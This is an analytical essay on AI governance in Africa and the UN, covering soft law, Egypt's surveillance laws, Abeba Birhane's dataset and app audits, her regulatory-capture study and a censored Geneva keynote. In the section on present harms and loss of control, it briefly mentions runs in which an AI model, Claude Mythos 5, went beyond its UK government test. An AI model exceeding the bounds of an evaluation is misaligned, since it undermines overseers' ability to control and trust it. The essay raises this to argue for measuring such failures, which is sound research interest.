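Ruttkamp-Bloem says values should guide the people who write legal norms. The best evidence that they do comes from Europe. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, traces the EU AI Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to the 2019 guidelines. It also credits preparatory soft law with shaping the Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024.

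The Global Campus of Human Rights notes critics' argument that voluntary principles can't replace real obligations. Companies have historically preferred codes of conduct to binding rules, presumably because breaking a code has fewer consequences. A government can also point to its ethics charter when people ask for a law. Ruttkamp-Bloem's slides list "ethics blue-washing", roughly using fine-sounding commitments as cover, among the downsides of self-regulation.

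The European cases show that soft law can contribute to binding law where legislators already intend to act. They provide little evidence about other places, and they leave out the guidelines that never led to legislation. The official who led UNESCO's work on the Recommendation wrote in the Mail & Guardian that it is guiding national strategies in more than 70 countries, but those strategies aren't laws either. Soft law does most harm when it replaces a binding rule that governments would otherwise have passed. No global AI treaty was in prospect in 2021, so the Recommendation probably did little harm of this kind. The risk is greater within a country, where a parliament could pass a law but may settle for a charter.

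### New rights for the age of AI

On 15 July 2025, experts met at Ruttkamp-Bloem's university to discuss an international AI bill of human rights. The meeting was the last of four consultations organised by a University of Oxford fellowship programme. Ayalew reports in *Pretoria Consultations* that some participants wanted a binding treaty, while others thought states would resist one and preferred declarations or guidelines. A few doubted that human rights law could deal with AI at all, given the ties between technology billionaires and governments.

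Participants suggested five rights:

- access to AI technologies
- control over the data that AI systems use
- fair algorithms and protection from bias
- decisions made by, and contact with, a human being
- transparency and explanation

They also discussed a right to protect mental integrity from manipulation by AI. Some objected that existing treaties already contain similar principles. Others proposed using the duties in Articles 27 and 28 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights as a basis for holding technology companies to account. This would avoid negotiating a new treaty, but the articles set out duties of individuals, so a court would have to interpret them broadly to cover a company.

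Ruttkamp-Bloem spoke on the public panel afterwards. Ayalew reports only the panellists' shared view that attention to power, knowledge, human interaction and ethics helps make human rights rules legitimate. Neither Ayalew nor the Centre for Human Rights, one of the hosts, reports whether Ruttkamp-Bloem wants new rights.

Her earlier statements suggest she would like much of the content and care less about the legal form. In the Munich interview she mentioned a right to integrity and a right not to be manipulated, which come close to the proposal on mental integrity. She also described what people are owed as "ethical entitlements", which place duties on governments and everyone else who develops or uses AI. This would fit the advice of the Israeli law professor Yuval Shany, who led the consultations. In a white paper from the series, he proposes seven principles for a future bill and recommends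 soft law for now.

### Farahat and the law in Egypt

Farahat came to AI from work on refugee law and surveillance. His biography on the conference site Sched lists years of legal work for refugees in Egypt, including a legal aid project with the UN refugee agency's Cairo office, and research on statelessness. He then turned to digital rights and co-wrote *Surveillance Law in Africa* (Roberts, Mohamed Ali and colleagues, 2021), a review of six countries. Its publisher, the Institute of Development Studies, says the researchers want companies to stop selling surveillance technology to states proven to violate privacy.

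According to his Sessionize profile, Farahat now advises the African Internet Governance Forum and belongs to two UNESCO expert networks, one on AI ethics and one on AI and the rule of law. He also sits on a UN working group on data governance. He seems to have said very little in public about the Advisory Body, so his contribution to it is unclear. The main source for his views on AI is his writing on Egypt.

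The fullest example is the *Egypt Country Report 2024*, published by Paradigm Initiative, an African digital rights organisation. The chapter has no byline, but the list of contributors in the organisation's *Digital Rights and Inclusion in Africa Report Londa 2024* (2025) credits it to Farahat. The chapter gives Egypt 32 points out of 60, including five out of five for its national AI strategy but only one out of five each for the privacy of communications and arbitrary arrests.

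The Egyptian constitution forbids the authorities to monitor communications without a reasoned court order for a specific period. Farahat shows how ordinary laws weaken this protection:

- The cybercrime law defines national security so vaguely that officials can decide for themselves what threatens it.
- The same law lets service providers keep users' data for 180 days without giving a reason for the period.
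- Parliament passed a data protection law in 2020, but by the end of 2024 the government had neither issued the regulations needed to apply it nor set up the authority to enforce it.

Police arrested people for Facebook posts that mocked the president, and prosecutors used the cybercrime law's "family values" article against women who posted videos on TikTok.

Egypt therefore poses problems for both sides of the argument about soft law. It adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and a charter for responsible AI in 2023 but still had no binding AI law in 2024, as critics of soft law would expect. Egypt earned its full marks for AI strategy by having the documents, and Farahat writes that the strategy was still in its first phase. Yet some of Egypt's binding laws have done more damage than its charter. A new AI law would help only if courts and regulators were willing to enforce it against the government.

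Farahat still wants parliament to regulate AI, either through a separate law or by changing existing ones. He argues that the cybercrime and data protection laws cover human acts, not what AI systems do. This isn't his best argument, because a person or organisation always decides to use the system, and the UNESCO Recommendation asks states to ensure that responsibility can always be traced to one. He also welcomes, as a first step, a parliamentary committee's plan to add provisions on AI to the cybercrime law. That seems risky given what he reports about the same law, since prosecutors could gain another vague offence to use against critics.

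Farahat is gentler in later work. In *Towards responsible use of artificial intelligence in science and research* (2026), he takes Egypt's strategies and achievements as signs that the country is ready to use AI in science. He still calls for frameworks on governance, data protection and ethics, and for guidelines with a section on neurotechnology, which reads or alters brain activity. He was also the lead expert for an assessment of Egypt's readiness for AI, which used a method UNESCO developed to put its Recommendation into practice. The EU paid for the assessment, and Egypt's communications ministry helped develop it and launched it with UNESCO, according to EU Neighbours South's *EU and Egypt Launch AI Readiness Report* (2025). Working with the ministry may explain some of the softer tone, though AI in laboratories is also a less contentious subject than police surveillance.

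## Abeba Birhane on measured harms and company power

Abeba Birhane studies AI systems themselves, while Farahat studies the laws that should restrain the people who use them. She examines the data that developers train the systems on and the research practices behind them, and bases her arguments on what she finds. She turned to this work partway through a doctorate in cognitive science because it had immediate consequences for people, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Assessing AI's Service to Humanity*. The foundation helps fund the AI Accountability Lab, which she founded at Trinity College Dublin in 2024.

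The AI Accountability Lab has a clear political position. Its *Our Work* traces some of the field's most persistent problems to "oppressive capitalist structures". This position matters more in studies that depend on researchers' interpretation than in those that mostly involve counting, but it is not a reason to dismiss the lab's findings.

### Auditing datasets and apps

Birhane is best known for auditing datasets that pair images with text, including LAION, once among the largest. A dataset audit systematically checks the material used to train a model for harmful, biased or unlawful content. Such audits have found pornography, misogynistic stereotypes and hateful text. In a 2025 talk, transcribed in Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025), she showed that searching LAION for "African" returned clichéd pictures, while "European" returned mostly maps and flags. This shows that the stereotype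 is in the data, but not how common it is or how strongly a model trained on the data would repeat it.

The German non-profit behind LAION took its largest collection offline in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found links in it to suspected images of child sexual abuse, and released a cleaned version in 2024. The discovery supported Birhane's wider point that developers were training models on material nobody had checked properly.

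Companies can't fix a bad dataset simply by filtering it more, because filtering can also do damage. On the podcast Computer Says Maybe, Birhane described how Google filtered a huge collection of web text with a list of over 400 banned words. Other auditors found that the filter removed a disproportionate amount of African American English and of writing by gay and transgender people, including material on sexual health.

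Auditors also need access. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In March 2026, researchers at the lab, not including Birhane, reported that only four providers had done so, all with small or open-source models (ADAPT Centre, *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*, 2026). Unfortunately, the most open developers therefore get the most scrutiny.

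Birhane doesn't think more audits will automatically help. Her 2024 review of the field, summarised in *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), warned of "audit-washing", in which powerful organisations use audits to look accountable when they aren't. Auditors should decide why they are assessing a system and what they want to achieve, as well as how to measure it.

The method worked well in a recent study from the lab, *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated apps that simulate a friend or romantic partner. The team, which included Birhane, listed over 130 apps and chose the five most popular that fitted its criteria: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher followed a script on each, from creating an account to buying and cancelling a subscription. Two others then independently labelled what happened in the later rounds.

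They looked for "dark patterns", designs that steer or mislead users to benefit the designer at the user's expense. They found 87 cases in which an app made false or misleading statements, or hid or delayed important information, and disagreed about only four. Linky has slot-machine games, and HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opens a chat.

The researchers chose apps mainly for their popularity, so they did not simply pick the worst ones. The study doesn't show that any user became dependent or was harmed, because it examined the apps' design and not their effects. But a consumer regulator could act on a misleading subscription page without waiting for that evidence.

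### Algorithmic colonization

Birhane's main argument about the continent, made in the essay *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), is that technology companies gain control similar to what colonial states took by force. They do this by owning the digital infrastructure on which people depend. In her view, they pursue profit but describe the work as development. One of her examples is Facebook's project to map Africa's population from satellite images. Facebook presented the map as help for aid agencies, but Birhane objected that the company had given itself authority over knowledge about where Africans live.

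Her second claim is that imported systems carry the assumptions of the places they come from. This goes further than Ndiaye's warning about colonization, which is mostly about who owns the data and infrastructure. If Birhane is right, an African company that bought a foreign system outright would still have to deal with those assumptions.

The evidence she gave in 2025 supports this only indirectly. In one audit she cited, researchers gave leading models the same remark in standard American English and in another dialect. The models associated the standard version with intelligence and the other with laziness and stupidity. Such a model could plausibly misjudge a Kenyan job applicant, but researchers would have to test it on Kenyan English to know.

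She also said that more representative data won't solve many of the problems unless the "extractive" business behind it changes. That view is in tension with the Advisory Body's final report, which proposed better datasets and a global fund that companies would contribute to.

The fear that outsiders will use Africans as test subjects has a precedent. In their 2026 study of industry influence, Birhane and her co-authors cite Pfizer's trial of an experimental antibiotic for meningitis in Nigeria, in which at least 11 people died. The case concerns medicine, but it makes Ndiaye's worry about secret testing easier to understand.

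The weakness of the colonization argument is that a foreign, profitable system can also be useful. A flood warning from a model built with IBM is worth having if it arrives in time. A system's foreign origin is a good reason to test it locally and read the contract carefully, but it doesn't determine whether people are better off with the system.

### Counting industry influence

Birhane's largest project of 2026 concerns regulatory capture, in which public authorities come to serve the industry they oversee. For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), seven experts met weekly for over ten months to discuss news reports. Drawing on earlier research as well, they listed 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, private meetings, and officials moving into industry jobs.

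The team then searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms. It drew 25 at random from a collection its experts had put together, and 75 from Reuters coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. It found 249 instances, and the most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and ways of evading the law. Eleven articles, all from Reuters, contained no instances.

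How often a mechanism or argument appeared depended heavily on who had chosen the articles:

| Mechanism or argument | Experts' collection | Reuters sample |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Officials moving to or from industry | 24% | 5% |
| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 24% | 13% |
| Rules as "red tape" | 28% | 11% |

The Reuters column is the better guide because the experts had collected the other articles for seeming relevant to capture. Even the Reuters figures cover only what journalists reported. Lobbyists prefer privacy, so the 3 percent figure is probably a poor measure of how much lobbying went on.

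The labels also needed a lot of interpretation. Two people read each article separately. Before they compared notes, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, which catches mistakes but can't show that another team would reach the same answers. For example, one mechanism is "government adopting industry framing". A minister who repeats a company's argument may have been influenced by the company, or may have considered the argument and agreed with it, and a news article seldom reveals which.

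Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether it changes regulation, but they still conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency. They may be right, but the study can't establish that. Its main contribution is the list, which an African regulator could use to check its own dealings with companies. The Reuters search covered policy in the US, the EU and the UK, so someone would need to repeat it with African news.

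### What generative AI is good for

In July 2025 Birhane told Goudarzi that she found it hard to see how generative AI could be a net positive (*AI for good, with caveats*, 2025). She pointed to the energy and water that data centres use, the data that companies take without consent, and the badly paid workers who label data and moderate disturbing content. She noted that even a toaster has to pass rigorous tests before it goes on sale, while AI companies face few such requirements.

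Birhane wanted developers to stop building ever larger general models and instead build small ones for specific purposes, controlled by small communities. She also wanted them to use AI to help people instead of catching them. For example, courts use algorithms to predict who will reoffend, but nobody makes money from a tool that helps former prisoners return to society.

Her talk that week also relied on AI's failures. Her best example was Smart Check, an algorithm that Amsterdam built to assess welfare applications. The city left out age, nationality and postcode, used only 15 criteria and invited outside criticism, but still had to stop the project. Birhane concluded that an algorithm can't solve an inherently social problem. But the failure of one careful attempt doesn't prove that every attempt must fail, and careful testing is meant to let a city notice trouble and stop, as Amsterdam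 did.

Any general claim that these systems fail to deliver is now out of date. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 came from the kind of large, general model that Birhane wanted to abandon. Her claim about the net effect is harder to refute, because the proof doesn't raise content moderators' pay or reduce the resources used to cool data centres. But there is now much more benefit to weigh against those harms than there was in 2025.

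In October 2026 the AI Accountability Lab's *AIAL Statement on Generative AI and Scientific Integrity* (2026) made not using generative AI the default in the lab's research. Members may use it if they can justify doing so, which is easiest for writing code, but the lab strongly questions its use for generating hypotheses or drawing conclusions. One of the lab's reasons is that companies keep changing and retiring their models, so other scientists may be unable to repeat a study that relied on one.

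This is a strong objection to trusting data labels produced by a model. It hardly applies to a proof that a computer has checked line by line, since the proof's validity doesn't depend on the model. The default also limits how much gets labelled. In the capture study, the researchers annotated 75 of the 181 Reuters articles that had passed the relevance check. A model could have labelled all of them while people checked a sample. The human readers disagreed so often at first that it is not obvious the result would have been worse.

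### Present harms and loss of control

When she joined the Advisory Body, Birhane told Trinity College Dublin that talk about AI overemphasises "abstract potential and future benefits" and neglects "actual concrete harms". She said a handful of companies benefit, while people at the margins of society often bear the harm. She promised to do her best to bring these questions into the body's discussions. It is hard to tell whether she succeeded, because the body's report does not attribute its parts to individual members.

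Her complaint was about exaggerated benefits, and she did not mention extinction. Extinction is also not among the 11 arguments that her 2026 study found people using to justify industry influence. Some critics of the industry call extinction risk a distraction from present harms, but these statements don't commit Birhane to that view, or to Thigo's view that existential risk should be redefined for Africa.

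Her reasoning implies that present harms should take priority over forecasts about future systems. Researchers can document a biased dataset or a misleading app today, identify the company responsible and ask a regulator to act. Forecasts are much harder to check, and they may help companies by making their products sound immensely powerful. AlgorithmWatch states a similar position more explicitly in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously but thinks that outsized attention to superintelligence weakens governance, because highly capable models already need rules.

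People who worry about loss of control can accept nearly all of this and still object to waiting for measured harm, because nobody could audit a permanent loss of control afterwards. Birhane's toaster example supports their objection, since regulators require a test before a house burns down.

The two kinds of work also overlap. Both need the access to models that Thigo asks for, and both need regulators who don't depend on the companies they supervise. If companies can weaken rules on discrimination, they can also weaken rules on dangerous capabilities.

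Some harms once considered speculative can also now be measured. Researchers could count and examine the runs in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its UK government test. These failures provide little evidence about extinction, but they are the kind of evidence Birhane's method requires, so her approach gives auditors a reason to study loss of control.

### The keynote in Geneva

Birhane's best-known clash with a UN organisation came after her time on the Advisory Body. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) had invited her every year to join a panel or an informal chat at AI for Good, its annual summit in Geneva, and she had declined. In 2025 it offered her a keynote on the main stage. She told Computer Says Maybe that because the organisers knew her from the Advisory Body, she thought they might be opening up to criticism.

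Birhane's *AI for Good [Appearance?]* (2025) gives the fullest account of what followed. She sent an abstract more than a month before the talk and her slides a week before. On 8 July, about two hours before she was due to speak, the organisers told her that the talk needed substantial changes. She could either have a fireside chat without slides or remove the material they objected to.

They went through the slides one by one. Birhane took out every mention of Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes". She told Goudarzi that she also removed a slide linking Meta to illegal downloading of data. She refused to remove a slide that called for "No AI for War Crimes" and showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers suggested adding hundreds of other logos so it would not single out those companies, then told her to withdraw. About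 ten minutes later they changed their minds. Another speaker had casually suggested that she call the New York Times, and Birhane suspects this helped.

She gave the talk and still said much of what the organisers had apparently wanted to avoid. She named Microsoft and Google, accused them of working with governments that enable war crimes, and called on the UN to end its partnerships with such companies. She asked governments to regulate cloud computing as a technology with both civilian and military uses. She compared using existing AI to solve complex political problems to "building with rotting wood and expecting a palace".

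She cited the International Energy Agency for a conservative estimate that data centres would use about 4.5 percent of the world's energy, but the agency's projections are for electricity, which is about a fifth of energy use, and its main forecast for 2030 was nearer 3 percent. She ended more warmly, calling her appearance on the main stage "a good start". The official video lacks the first five or six minutes, and Birhane says nobody told her why.

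Afterwards she counted the main-stage speakers. Of 82, 37 came from industry, five from academia and three from civil society. The other 37 presumably came mostly from governments and international organisations. Industry did not have a majority, but it had more than four times as many speakers as academia and civil society combined, which is a strange balance for a summit about the public good.

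The ITU told Coda Story that all speakers are welcome to share their personal viewpoints, but did not deny demanding cuts. Birhane said nobody from the ITU or the summit had contacted her or apologized. Mozilla later invited her to give the full talk at its festival.

Being a former UN adviser did not protect Birhane from pressure to cut criticism, even though she had submitted it in advance. It is unclear who wanted the cuts. Birhane thinks the summit serves its sponsors, and the logos are a good reason to suspect that. But the organisers also cut references to Israel and Gaza, which suggests diplomatic caution as well, and there is no direct evidence that any company or government asked for the cuts.

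A second case suggests that speakers run into trouble when they name whom they are criticising. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that the UN's Internet Governance Forum removed criticism of Saudi Arabia from a workshop video. The workshop also covered Latin American countries, but the forum cut only the references to Saudi Arabia. It cited a rule that participants should discuss issues and not particular governments, organisations or people, and said that nobody could appeal.

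General criticism seems to fare better. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that someone asked the president of the UN General Assembly on stage at the 2026 AI for Good summit how the Global South could get more than "a performative seat at the table". She replied that the UN is the sum of its 193 member states.

Two cases can't show how often UN forums do this, because speakers who quietly agree to cuts leave no public record. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* describes the ITU's summit as marked by "corporate capture", but it relies on the share of industry speakers and on Birhane's case, so it adds no independent evidence. The ITU could help settle the question by publishing its rules for speakers and a list of the changes it requests.
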